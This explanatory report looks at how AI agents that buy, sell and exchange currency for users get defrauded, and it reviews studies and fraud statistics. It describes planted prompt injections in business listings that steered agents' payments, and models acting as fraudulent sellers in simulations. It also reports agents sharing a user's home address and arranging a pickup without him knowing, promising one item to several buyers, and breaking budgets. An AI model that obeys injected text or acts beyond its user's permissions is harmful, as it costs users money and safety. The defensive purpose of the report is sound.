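# Protecting AI agents from fraud when they trade with strangers for a user

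## AI agents and markets where strangers trade

A delegated agent is an AI model with tools that searches, negotiates or pays for a user without the user taking each step. The user is the person whose money or goods the agent handles. The counterparty is the other party to the trade, who may be a person, a business or another agent. People have begun to use delegated agents to buy, sell and exchange currency, including in markets where the two sides know nothing about each other and fraud is common.

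These agents reached a wide public in 2026. In September, Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse, which can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a figure from the National Retail Federation, a trade body, that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend, though using AI can mean just asking a chatbot for gift ideas.

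eBay and other online businesses are writing policies to block AI agents, and some users are finding ways around them, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026). Meta has instead built AI replies to buyers into Facebook Marketplace, where people in the US and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day (Meta, 2026).

### The parts of a delegated agent

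An AI agent is built around a language model, which reads and writes text. Some of what the model writes is a request to use a tool, for example to search for used bicycles under $100. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats, so the agent can keep working while its user does something else.

The model works from instructions written partly by the developer and partly by the user. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their buyer agents a fairly typical set. They gave each agent a product description, the retail price and a budget, and told it to get the lowest possible price, reject any deal above the budget and avoid revealing the budget unless necessary.

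An agent's tools determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can only search will at worst waste its user's time. One that can send messages can make promises and give away private details, and one with access to a wallet or bank account can lose money directly. Muse pays through a service that generates a one-time card number, which hides the user's real card details from the shop.

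Most agents also have a memory, which is stored information that the software gives the model when it seems relevant. A seller's agent might store the seller's address, lowest acceptable price and free evenings. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying that a user can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

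The user has no control over the remaining part. To trade, an agent has to read what other people write: listings, reviews, web pages and the counterparty's messages. This text reaches the model through the same channel as the user's instructions. Developers train models to follow the user and treat everything else as information, but training makes that separation likely without guaranteeing it.

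### Who moves first

Suppose a stranger advertises a used phone for $200 and wants the money before shipping it. Once the buyer has paid, the seller has both the $200 and the phone, and gains nothing by shipping it. If the seller ships the phone first, the buyer has the same incentive not to pay. Whoever pays or delivers first can lose everything they put in, so two honest people who cannot verify each other's honesty may not trade at all.

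Buyers and sellers are both defrauded in practice. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an eBay seller who mailed empty packages, and Facebook Marketplace sellers who handed over goods after seeing fake payment confirmations. Language models have also made fraud very cheap to commit. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models posed as sellers who give an item away and ask the buyer to pay only for delivery. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

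Ordinary commerce has several ways of making it safer to pay or deliver first. An established shop would lose more in reputation and future customers than it would gain by cheating one buyer on the sale of a phone. If it cheats anyway, the buyer has its name and address and knows whom to sue.

Card payments also help because they are reversible, meaning the payer can cancel or claw back the money after it appears to have arrived. A buyer who pays by card and receives nothing can usually dispute the charge and recover the money through the bank. Cash, most cryptocurrency transfers and many instant bank transfers are irreversible in practice, so the payer gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. Reversibility mostly shifts the risk to the seller, who can ship the goods and then lose the payment as well. An agent may therefore need a different payment method when it sells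 than when it buys.

Ratings give private traders some of the reputation that a shop has through its name. A seller who cheats one buyer gets a bad review, and later buyers stay away. This works as long as the reviews are real, the trader wants to keep trading under the same name, and the profit from one fraud is smaller than the value of a good record.

In escrow, a third party or a program holds money or goods until agreed conditions are met. The buyer of the phone pays the escrow holder, the seller sees that the money is there and posts the phone, and the holder releases the money when the phone arrives. The traders have to trust the holder instead of each other.

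Large online marketplaces combine several of these protections, even when the sellers are private individuals. A peer-to-peer market is one where individuals trade directly with one another. The better-run ones verify accounts, keep ratings and process payments themselves. An informal market is a peer-to-peer market with little or no verified identity, buyer protection or legal recourse. The usual example is trading through chat groups, where the counterparty is a username that its owner can replace in a minute. Payment is typically by cash or direct transfer, and any "ratings" may be screenshots that the trader supplies. Escrow exists only if the two sides arrange it, so a fraudster can propose an escrow holder they control.

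Person-to-person currency exchange is especially exposed to fraud. One person sends local currency, perhaps by bank transfer, and the other sends dollars or a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Some cryptocurrency exchanges run boards for these trades and hold the seller's tokens in escrow until the bank transfer arrives, but in a chat group nobody holds the tokens. A stablecoin transfer also settles within minutes and the sender can't recall it, while a bank may still reverse its transfer. Someone who exchanges an irreversible payment for a reversible one has in effect paid first, even if both payments appear on the screen at the same moment.

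Getting money back after a fraud is hard for people and will be no easier for agents, so most of the protection has to come before the payment. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points out that fast payment systems and rapid laundering limit recovery.

### Project Deal: a market without fraudsters

The best-documented real trade between delegated agents took place under much easier conditions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified market among the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each agent had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's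 chat system without asking their users for approval. At the end the employees met and exchanged the goods.

The agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Participants rated individual deals at around 4 for fairness, the middle of a seven-point scale on which a score at either end meant that one side had got a bad deal. 46% said they would pay for such a service.

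Anthropic also ran three further copies of the market in parallel, which did not lead to real exchanges. In the real market and one copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker one. This allowed a comparison of what the same goods fetched in different hands:

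| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person, Opus against Haiku | about 2 more with Opus |
| Price of the same item, Opus selling | $2.68 higher on average |
| Price of the same item, Opus buying | $2.45 lower on average |
| One broken folding bike, same buyer and seller | $65 when Opus sold it, $38 when Haiku did |

The mean price was only $20.05, so a couple of dollars per item is a noticeable share. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Users of the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, since they rated their deals as fair as other users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

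Project Deal shows that agents can find a match and agree on a price for real goods in ordinary language. It provides little evidence about trade between strangers, because its design removed the problem of who pays or delivers first. The participants were volunteers who worked for the same employer and knew they would meet, so anyone who failed to deliver would have had to answer to a colleague. In effect, Anthropic verified everyone's identity. It also handled all the payments, so agents sent no money themselves, and it adjusted each person's $100 gift card afterwards to reflect their trades. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially adversarial, and that it does not think people should deploy agents without human sign-off.

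The finding about unnoticed losses probably also applies to trade between strangers. If people cannot tell that their agent got a poor price from a friendly colleague, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent did well against someone trying to cheat it.

### Lies, planted instructions and plain mistakes

A user can lose money because the agent acts on a lie, follows instructions that the counterparty planted in text, or makes a mistake without being deceived. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

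Lying to an agent is a form of social engineering, which means using deception or pressure, rather than breaking into a system, to get a person or an agent to act against the user's interest. Pressure can be enough, as when reporters in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). In the simulated frauds of *ScamWorld* (2026), agents that had already raised a concern about a payment still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 cases.

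Prompt injection is text from a third party that an AI model treats as an instruction when it should treat the text only as information. Unlike a lie, which misinforms an agent that is still trying to serve its user, an injection makes the agent follow someone else's instructions.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both lies and injected instructions in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. In their descriptions, some businesses claimed awards they had never won or invented thousands of happy customers. Others added a passage disguised as a system instruction, which told customers' agents to choose that business regardless of other factors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injected instructions often diverted every payment to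 the cheating business, and the small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials and reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash coped well with the ordinary lies but was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant market. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but Gemini's split results are a good reason to test for lies and injections separately. The two can also overlap, as the strongest injection included the lie that a rival restaurant had closed after an outbreak of E. coli.

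Agents also make mistakes when no one is deceiving them, often enough to matter. Zhu and colleagues had agents bargain over real products and found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted deals above its budget in almost 12% of cases, the highest rate of the nine models tested. Some agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had asked for their budget. Wang and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5, in a simulated second-hand market. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Agents also confirmed purchases before the scheduled delivery.

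Within weeks of the launch of Muse, Meta's AI agent, Toronto content creator Matt Robb let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know about the visit. Meta had advertised that Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions, but Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it was unclear whether the agent had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb said a standing message setting let Muse arrange the pickup.

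The buyer in that case was honest and left without a keyboard, but a burglar could have obtained the same address by asking the same question, without lying or planting any instructions. Fraudsters could also exploit other habits that look harmless. In the market that Bansal and colleagues built, agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which a fraudster could exploit by answering quickly.

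## How buyers, sellers and currency traders are cheated

A fraudulent trade usually looks normal until the victim has given the fraudster control of the money or goods. The loss shows later, sometimes weeks later. A check helps only if it happens before control passes. The important details of each fraud are therefore what the victim believes at that moment and what they could have checked instead.

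Most of these frauds are older than AI agents, and police forces, consumer agencies and cryptocurrency exchanges wrote most of the warnings about them for people. The warnings also apply to agents because an agent reads the same listings, messages and receipts that a person would.

### Frauds against buyers

In the simplest case, the goods never arrive. A seller advertises something at a good price, answers a few questions and asks for payment before shipping. The buyer pays by bank transfer or payment app and starts to worry only when the delivery date has passed. The seller can delay the buyer's suspicion further with excuses about the courier.

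Rahman and Sultana (2026), in *Bonik Somiti*, surveyed 124 people who trade through social media in Bangladesh and interviewed 36 people involved in that trade. Of the 87 buyers in the survey, 52 had paid in full for something that never came, and 18 had lost a part payment of 20–50% of the price. A seller who has no goods profits from even a part payment, though paying that way feels safer. Taking payment up front for goods, money or a service that never comes is called advance-fee fraud.

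Seeing the goods before paying would stop most of this. Scamwatch, an Australian government service, tells buyers always to inspect expensive items such as cars and boats first, and not to pay if the name on the receiving account doesn't match the seller's. An agent can't inspect the goods itself, but it can hold back payment until its user has. For cheaper goods sent by post, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggests looking for several photos of the actual item, because a stock photo doesn't show that the seller has the item. This check is weaker now that image generators can produce convincing pictures of items that don't exist.

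In the "free item, just pay delivery" fraud, the seller offers to give away something bulky, such as garden furniture. A price that is too good is usually a warning sign, but here it reassures buyers because they seem to have little to lose. The seller then discourages collection and offers delivery for a modest fee, paid in advance through an app. The furniture does not exist, and the seller keeps the fee. Many victims probably never report the fraud because the sum is small.

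The simulated version in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, where the same model played both seller and buyer, gives some idea of which kinds of caution help. The fee was $70, and if the buyer resisted, the seller could offer to take half in advance and half on delivery. Some buyers were told to be uneasy about paying in advance, but to accept if something reduced their risk. They paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the fraud, almost always after the seller offered to split the fee. Others wanted evidence that they could find the seller again, such as a full name or a phone number, and paid in only 21%.

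Even demanding evidence failed when the seller made it up. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the most guarded buyers and got paid in all 16. A phone number proves nothing unless someone calls it. Insisting on payment at the door is a better defence, and an agent can do it as well as a person can. As the seller, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to those terms in all 30 of its conversations with the guarded buyers, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 29 of 30 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26 of 30. A human fraudster would more likely disappear when asked for those terms, which protects the buyer equally well.

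Buyers whose goods are worse than described find out when they open the parcel or after the first wash. Rahman and Sultana heard from 38 buyers about sellers who had used edited images, filters or overlays to hide defects or add a brand logo. One interviewee ordered framed Islamic calligraphy and received a piece with a different finish and materials. The seller eventually admitted that the picture was AI-generated and that the business had no artist who could make such a piece.

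This fraud is hard to prove because the seller did deliver something, and honest people also disagree about quality. Returning the goods can leave the buyer worse off, because a buyer who sends them back before the refund arrives has again moved first. In the same survey, 45 buyers said sellers had refused a return, in some cases after promising to accept one, and 17 had sent the goods back and received no refund.

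An agent can do some of the preparation, such as getting the seller's answers about condition in writing, as the FTC recommends, and treating words such as "refurbished" or "as is" as a sign that the item is probably not in top condition. It can also search for the same photos under other names. An administrator of a fraud-warning group told Rahman and Sultana about a handbag seller who had drawn repeated complaints for taking advances and not delivering. A few months later, the same photos and captions reappeared with a new page name, administrator and phone number. An agent can't check qualities such as the feel of a fabric by searching, so someone still has to inspect the goods before the buyer has paid in full.

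### Frauds against sellers

Some buyers cheat sellers with forged payment notices. The buyer agrees to the price, often without haggling, and says the money is on its way. The seller then gets a screenshot, email or text message that appears to confirm the payment, believes the money has arrived and hands over the goods. The seller discovers that it never arrived when they next check their account closely.

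One seller whom Rahman and Sultana interviewed took several days to discover that he had been cheated. He had received a screenshot of a receipt and a text message on the number he used for bKash, a Bangladeshi mobile payment service. The two matched, so he shipped the order. While adding up his sales later, he noticed that money was missing, and a bKash agent confirmed that he had not been paid. He had treated the receipt and the text message as independent evidence, but the fraudster probably faked both.

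The same trick works face to face. West Mercia Police (2026), in England, warned in September of buyers who come to the door, appear to pay through a fake banking app and leave with the goods. ROCU, the network of regional organised crime units in the UK police, advises sellers to keep the goods until their own bank confirms the payment. Nothing the buyer shows them proves payment, including a screen with a pending transfer.

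An agent that can read the user's account can easily check whether a payment has arrived. Many users will be reluctant to allow that, and may think it safer to connect only their email. But this makes the agent easier to cheat, because it can't check a forged payment email against the account.

Some fake notices are designed to steal the seller's bank login instead of the goods, and the seller can lose everything in the account. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fake Buyers On Online Marketplaces* (2025) describes the steps. Once the price is settled, the seller receives an email that looks like the marketplace's order confirmation, with a link for collecting the payment. The link leads to a copy of a bank's website, where the seller types in personal details. From 1 January to 12 February 2025, at least 189 people lost a total of at least 303,000 Singapore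 dollars this way.

An agent can reliably check by ignoring the link and opening the real site from a saved address. It's better still if the agent doesn't have the password. Agents also seem somewhat more careful about this kind of fraud than about others. In *ScamWorld*, which tested them on reconstructed fraudulent websites, they made payments more readily than they gave up credentials or cryptocurrency wallet details.

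In an overpayment fraud, the buyer claims to have paid too much and asks for the difference back. The seller believes the extra money belongs to the buyer and sends a refund from their own funds. The original payment then turns out to be fake, or the buyer cancels it. A seller who has already shipped the item loses both the item and the refund.

The excuse for the extra amount varies. In the FTC's account of frauds that imitate PayPal, the buyer claims to have added money for shipping and asks for some of it back by wire transfer. Dart Bank's *Selling stuff online* mentions a buyer who claims to have paid twice by accident. NAB, an Australian bank, warns of buyers who say a payment failed because the seller lacks a "business" account with PayID, a service for sending money to a phone number or email address. The buyer claims to have sent extra money to upgrade the account, and a fake email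 supports the claim. PayID itself is legitimate, as South Australia's Consumer and Business Services points out, so a request to use it isn't evidence for or against fraud.

Cheques make the fraud harder to spot because the money can appear in the account for a while, so checking the balance isn't enough. If a counterfeit cheque fails after the bank has credited it, the seller has to repay the bank, even after withdrawing the funds, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Someone bought something I was selling online and sent me a check*. An easy rule for every version of the fraud is to send nothing back and let the buyer cancel the original payment through the bank or payment service. An agent that only sells has no reason to send money to buyers, so its user can withhold that power.

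It is harder to protect against a payment that is real when the goods change hands but is reversed later. The buyer may cancel a transfer or dispute a card charge. Police in Canberra were investigating a group that obtained vehicles and other expensive goods partly in this way, according to Reverse Australia's *Canberra Sellers Warned After Spike in Online Payment Scams*. The buyer may also pay from a stolen account, and the reversal starts when the owner reports the theft. In the FTC's example, a seller ships a car after receiving real money from a real PayPal account, then learns that the buyer had no right to use the account. PayPal has protections for sellers in that position, so it is worth reading the conditions before shipping.

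The seller in these cases checked the balance, and it was correct, but the seller also needed to know whether anyone could still take the money back. An agent can look up the payment method's rules and compare the payer's name with the buyer's. However, it can't easily recognise a stolen account when the fraudster is also using the owner's name, and waiting until the payment can no longer be disputed could take months.

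### Frauds in currency exchange

On exchange boards that hold the seller's tokens in escrow, the buyer sends ordinary money to the seller's bank account and marks the order as paid, and the seller presses a button to release the tokens. The exchange doesn't control the bank transfer and relies on what the two traders confirm. Control passes with the press of the button. Binance's *Fake Proof of Payment Scams in P2P Crypto Trading* (2025) includes a disclaimer that the company, a large cryptocurrency exchange, has neither the right nor the obligation to resolve disputes over a completed payment. ("P2P" is short for peer-to-peer.)

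The basic fraud is again the forged payment notice, but here the seller hands over an asset whose transfer can't be reversed. The buyer marks the order as paid, sends an edited screenshot of a bank transfer or a link to an imitation bank website, and presses for a quick release, sometimes, according to Binance, by inventing a medical emergency or threatening legal action. The seller releases the stablecoins and later finds that no money came. Binance advises sellers to check the receipt for altered fonts and mismatched logos, which may catch a careless forgery. It also advises them never to rely on proof that the buyer provides, which is much better advice and makes checking the receipt unnecessary.

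Fraudsters can also cheat a seller with a genuine receipt. Binance's *Common P2P scams and how to avoid them* (2023) describes two accomplices who place separate orders with one seller at almost the same time, for $5,000 and $6,000 of cryptocurrency. A single payment of $5,000 arrives, and the seller counts it towards the first order. The second buyer then pays only $1,000 and reuses the $5,000 receipt to cover the rest. The seller releases $11,000 of cryptocurrency but receives only $6,000. Because both payments were real, the seller needed to match each one to a single order as well as confirm that it had arrived.

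Software is good at that kind of bookkeeping, but an agent can still be cheated. If each buyer's conversation runs separately, two copies of the agent may look at the same bank balance and each conclude that its own buyer has paid. The copies need a shared record that prevents the same payment from being counted twice.

Another trick, aimed at cryptocurrency buyers, works in the opposite direction. After the buyer has paid, someone posing as the payment app's customer service says that the payment failed, that a refund is coming and that the buyer should cancel the order. BingX, another exchange, warns that anyone who cancels loses the money. The buyer's own payment history would have shown that the transfer went through. DL News' *How crypto traders fall victim to scammers as $130bn sector remains unregulated* reports a similar tactic described by Russia's interior ministry, in which fraudsters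 pose as employees of trading platforms, set up fake support chats and send official-looking messages about deposits.

#### Payment from a third person's account

In third-party payment fraud, the fraudster gets one victim to pay another. An example in Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, begins with an advertisement for a heavily discounted iPhone. A buyer asks where to send the money. Meanwhile, the fraudster has opened a trade with an honest cryptocurrency trader, who has supplied bank details for payment. The fraudster gives those details to the phone buyer.

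The phone buyer sends the money and expects a phone. The trader sees the expected amount arrive, assumes the fraudster sent it and releases the cryptocurrency, which the fraudster keeps. Neither victim knows the other exists. When no phone comes, the phone buyer reports a fraud, and the account that received the money is the trader's.

At first the trader has lost nothing, because the payment for the tokens was real. The loss appears when the bank blocks the account or the police get in touch. Logging in and checking the balance carefully protects a trader from forged receipts, but not from this fraud.

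Many people may act as the trader without knowing it. The Bank of Russia (2025) describes illegal exchanges and online casinos that settle their accounts by matching strangers' payments. A casino player gives a card number to collect winnings, the organisers pass it to drug buyers, and the player receives the drug money believing the casino has paid. The central bank warns that such customers can have their accounts blocked and may become directly involved in crime.

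A seller's account can also be frozen after a trade in which the right person paid. Binance's *How to Prevent My Bank Account from Being Frozen in P2P Transactions* (2019, updated 2023) reports cases where buyers paid honest sellers, moved the cryptocurrency to another platform and lost it to a fraudster there. After the buyers went to the authorities, the honest sellers' accounts were frozen along with the fraudsters'. BingX gives the same explanation, and says that payments from third parties' accounts and payment notes that mention cryptocurrency can also cause freezes.

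Sellers of ordinary goods run this risk as well. Verdictum, an Indian legal news site, reports that the jeweller Malabar Gold and Diamonds went to the Delhi High Court after its accounts were frozen over third parties' complaints of fraud by one of its customers. Officials had marked about 13.7 million rupees in the accounts as disputed, though the jeweller said nobody had filed a complaint against it. In April 2026 the Allahabad High Court, also in India, ruled that police may freeze money in suspected cybercrime cases without prior notice, but only the tainted amount and not the whole account, according to Supreme Today's *Frozen Assets Unthawed*. The ruling limits the damage for account holders in that court's jurisdiction, but it doesn't give them back the disputed sum.

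Comparing the payer's name with the counterparty's verified name catches most third-party payments. If the names differ, Binance tells sellers to keep the tokens, raise a dispute on the platform and refund the money to the account it came from. Sending it to any other account would complete the fraud. TechCabal's *Crypto's dark side* describes how many Nigerian traders insist on matching names and refuse third parties' accounts. Some also reject money sent through payment processors such as Flutterwave, perhaps because it's harder to see who sent it. Fraudsters still get through, and in a chat group there may be no verified name to compare.

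Binance also warns of a related fraud it calls a man-in-the-middle scam, in which the fraudster gets the money and an innocent buyer gets the cryptocurrency. The fraudster contacts a trader through social media, poses as a reputable buyer and asks the trader to confirm some bank details by copying them into the chat of an order on the exchange. The order belongs to an unrelated buyer, who assumes the details are the trader's and pays the fraudster. The trader then releases the cryptocurrency to that buyer, and the exchange can do little because the important messages were sent outside it.

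The request to copy the details looks like a minor clerical favour and involves no payment, so an agent that needs approval only for payments might do it without asking. An agent can guard against this by giving out only account details that the user has stored, regardless of what a message says.

### Urgency, side channels, changed details and small fees

Most of these frauds use the same few tactics, each of which keeps the victim from making the check that would expose the fraud. The most obvious is urgency. Most forged receipts would fail if the seller waited an hour for the bank to confirm payment, so the buyer claims to have a sick relative, a courier at the door or a rival offer. Pressure can also affect what an AI model writes, and the model may have instructions to close deals quickly.

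A trader who agrees to leave the platform gives up its protections. Once a conversation moves to a messaging app, the marketplace no longer has a record of it to consult in a dispute, and the FTC warns that buyers who pay outside a marketplace's system lose any protection it offers. The fraudster can also more easily introduce another false party, such as a support worker or an escrow service that the fraudster controls. An agent needs a reason to treat leaving the platform as a serious step, because for software one message channel is much like another.

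A seller may change the payment details late in a trade, claiming a problem with the bank and sending a new account number, or asking for the sum to be divided among several accounts, which Scamwatch lists as a warning sign. Last-minute changes to a meeting place are a similar sign, and ROCU tells sellers not to accept them. An agent can easily compare every new detail with the earlier ones. Unless it is instructed to, however, it may simply treat the newest account number as correct, as it would a corrected delivery time.

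Small added fees exploit the victim's commitment to a deal. After agreeing to a purchase, the buyer learns of a charge for insurance, customs or an account upgrade, and it seems silly to lose the whole deal over a few dollars. In one *ScamWorld* case, an agent booking a rental transferred a $150 deposit to a private owner, although the website stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Some agents in those tests treated the user's original request as permission for any extra terms the website imposed. A person might pay a fee because they are embarrassed to ask about it, but an agent may not notice that there is anything to ask about. A series of small charges will also get through if the user has capped each payment but not the total.

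### An agent and a person as targets

Whether an agent can protect itself depends a good deal on what its user has connected it to:

| Fraud | Check to make first | Can an agent make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods never arrive | See the goods, or pay only on delivery | It can insist on these terms, but a person must look |
| Free item with a delivery fee | Collect the item, or pay at the door | It can refuse any other terms |
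| Goods worse than described | Inspect before paying | Mostly no; it can compare only photos and text |
| Forged notice or transfer receipt | Find the payment in the user's own account | Yes, if it can read the account |
| Link for "receiving" payment | Open the real site from a saved address | Yes |
| Overpayment | Send nothing back to the buyer | Yes |
| Payment reversed after delivery | Find out whether the payment is final | Partly; a stolen account can look normal |
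| One payment used for two orders | Match each payment to one order | Yes, with one record for all orders |
| Payment from a third person's account | Compare the payer's name with the verified name | Yes, if the bank and the market show both names |

An agent's main advantage is that it can do the dull checks every time. People know they should log in to the bank before releasing anything, but they skip it on the fortieth trade of the day or late at night. The Bangladeshi seller with the missing payment could have discovered the forgery before he shipped, but he found it only when he did his accounts. An agent with access to the account could have checked each message against it. The agent could also keep a full record of the trade, which a user may need later to explain a stranger's payment to a bank.

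An agent's disadvantages come from having only the information that reaches it as text or images. A person collecting a bicycle can ride it round the block, or notice that the seller knows little about it. Someone suspicious of a call from the bank can hang up and ring the number on their card, but many agents have no way to do this. *ScamWorld* had to add a visible warning sign to about half its websites because, on many reported sites, the fraud becomes apparent only after payment, so reading the page carefully beforehand would not reveal it.

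Agents may also misjudge who is trying to help them. In some conversations in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the model playing the seller dropped the role and warned the buyer of a likely fraud. One buyer dismissed such a warning as a prompt injection. Training a model to distrust instructions from strangers is sensible, but it can also make the model distrust their good advice.

The largest difference between an agent and a person may be that an agent has many copies. A story that fools one human seller may fail with the next, who is in a worse mood or has heard it before. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to react alike, and a fraudster with access to the model can test messages privately before sending them to a real agent. When GPT-6.1 Sol Pro played both buyer and seller, the simulated buyers paid the delivery fee in all 90 conversations under the three more trusting sets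 of instructions, and in none of the 30 under the guarded set. Using the same model for both roles means this isn't a clean measure of how buyers behave. Still, changing a few sentences of instructions took the buyers from always paying to never paying, and a developer's mistake in those sentences affects every user at once.

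## Deciding whether to delegate a trade

Before handing a trade to an agent, a user would like to know how often such trades are fraudulent and how much a fraud usually costs. Official statistics give a fair idea of the cost but almost no idea of the frequency, because they count reported frauds and leave out the honest trades in the same markets.

### Reported and estimated losses

US consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). About half of that money went to investment scams, which have little in common with the sale of a used phone. Online shopping fraud was the second most commonly reported kind in 2024, but it accounted for only $432 million of the more than $12 billion lost that year, according to FTC data reported by SecurityWeek.

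The FBI's "non-payment/non-delivery" category fits trade between strangers more closely. It covers sellers who ship goods and never get paid, and buyers who pay and receive nothing or something worse than promised. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 56,478 such complaints and losses of $503.4 million, or about $8,900 per complaint.

That average is a poor guide to an ordinary bad purchase. The median loss to online purchase scams was $68 in the BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), which draws on more than 146,000 reports to a website run by the Better Business Bureaus, a network of consumer organisations in the US and Canada. A few very large losses raise an average but barely move a median, and someone who paid for a nonexistent car is more likely to report it to the FBI than someone whose shoes never arrived. Other fraud data is similarly skewed. Among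 American victims aged 60 and over, 6% reported losing at least $100,000 each, and their losses made up 70% of the group's total, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

British figures come from banks, so they include victims who told their bank but never contacted the police or a consumer agency. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts 175,809 purchase scams in 2025, in which someone paid in advance by bank transfer for goods or services that never came. Victims lost £118.1 million, or £671 per case. The number of cases and the total loss are both the highest on record. The count leaves out card payments, failed attempts and sellers who lost their goods.

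Most victims tell no official body at all. The FTC cites a 2021 study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Several organisations have therefore tried to estimate the true total:

| Losses | Reported | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| All US consumers, 2024 (FTC) | over $12 billion | up to $195.9 billion |
| Americans aged 60 and over, 2025 (FTC) | $3 billion | $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion |
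| Online crime in the US, 2025 (FBI reports, Consumer Federation of America estimate) | $20.8 billion | $148.2 billion |

*New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the figures for older Americans, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) gives the estimate for online crime. The top of the FTC's range for older people is almost nine times the bottom. Where the true figure falls depends largely on whether people who lose large sums fail to report it as often as people who lose small ones, which the FTC says "is not well understood". The estimates are good evidence that fraud is much more common than the number of reports would indicate, but they are too rough to put a number on the risk of one trade.

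### How often people fall for a fraud

An agent's deception rate is the share of its encounters with fraud in which it takes the step that harms the user. The usual fraud figures for people aren't comparable, because they leave out everyone who met a fraud and didn't report it. Of those who reported a fraud to the FTC in 2024, 38% had lost money. In the BBB Institute's data for 2025, the share was 39.8%, down from 44.4% a year earlier.

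The share of fraud reports that include a loss depends partly on which incidents people report. In the BBB Institute's data, 89.3% of reports about online purchases included a loss, against 6.6% of reports about phishing. Many people recognise a phishing message, and some of them report it. A buyer usually discovers that a listing was fake by losing money to it, while someone who finds the listing suspicious and closes the page has little to report. The 89.3% therefore doesn't measure how often shoppers fall for fake listings, and an agent with a deception rate of 35% isn't necessarily safer than its user.

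People are not a very high standard for avoiding fraud, though. In the BBB Institute's survey of 2,820 people who had reported a scam, 14.7% said they had lost money at least three times.

### A survey of traders in Bangladesh

Rahman and Sultana's study of trade through social media is unusual because they asked traders how many of their deals had gone wrong. They surveyed 51 buyers, 24 sellers, 36 people who did both and 13 administrators of fraud-warning groups. Of these 124 people, 103 had encountered transaction fraud at least once. Fifty-two buyers had paid in full and received nothing. Thirty-two sellers had dealt with buyers who cancelled or failed to pay after the goods had shipped, and 28 sellers had dealt with buyers who took delivery and then didn't pay or blocked them.

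Buyers estimated that 2.7 of every 10 transactions involved some fraud or deception, and sellers estimated 3.2. The average buyer had lost about $30 in total and the average seller about $50. The largest total losses were $500 for a buyer and $700 for a seller.

These numbers are probably too high for the market as a whole. The researchers sent the survey to their contacts and to Facebook groups for buyers and sellers, and people with a bad experience had more reason to spend 10 or 15 minutes on it without pay. All but 11 of the respondents were 35 or younger. They answered from memory, and "deception" could include a flattering photo. The small losses suggest that many of the deceptions were that minor. A buyer who lost $30 in total over only ten purchases would have lost about $11 on each of the 2.7 bad ones. Most of these buyers had been trading for more than a year, so they had probably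 made more purchases and lost less on each bad one.

The 83% (103 out of 124) is also not the risk of a single trade. Even if only one trade in 20 is fraudulent, someone who makes 35 trades has an 83% chance of meeting at least one fraud.

The researchers found interviewees through other interviewees. They included four sellers who had received fake payment receipts apparently made with AI, and three administrators who had seen several posts about similar cases. The evidence that AI was involved is thin. For the forged bKash receipt, the evidence is that a bKash agent thought AI was probably used. Scammers can also fake receipts with ordinary image editing, and sellers can defend themselves the same way in either case.

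Hardly any of this fraud would appear in official statistics. Only eight survey respondents had gone to the police, while 65 said they mainly posted in fraud-warning groups on Facebook. Twelve had contacted a bank or payment service, but a bank worker said in an interview that these companies generally don't reverse completed payments, so traders in this market recover almost none of what they lose.

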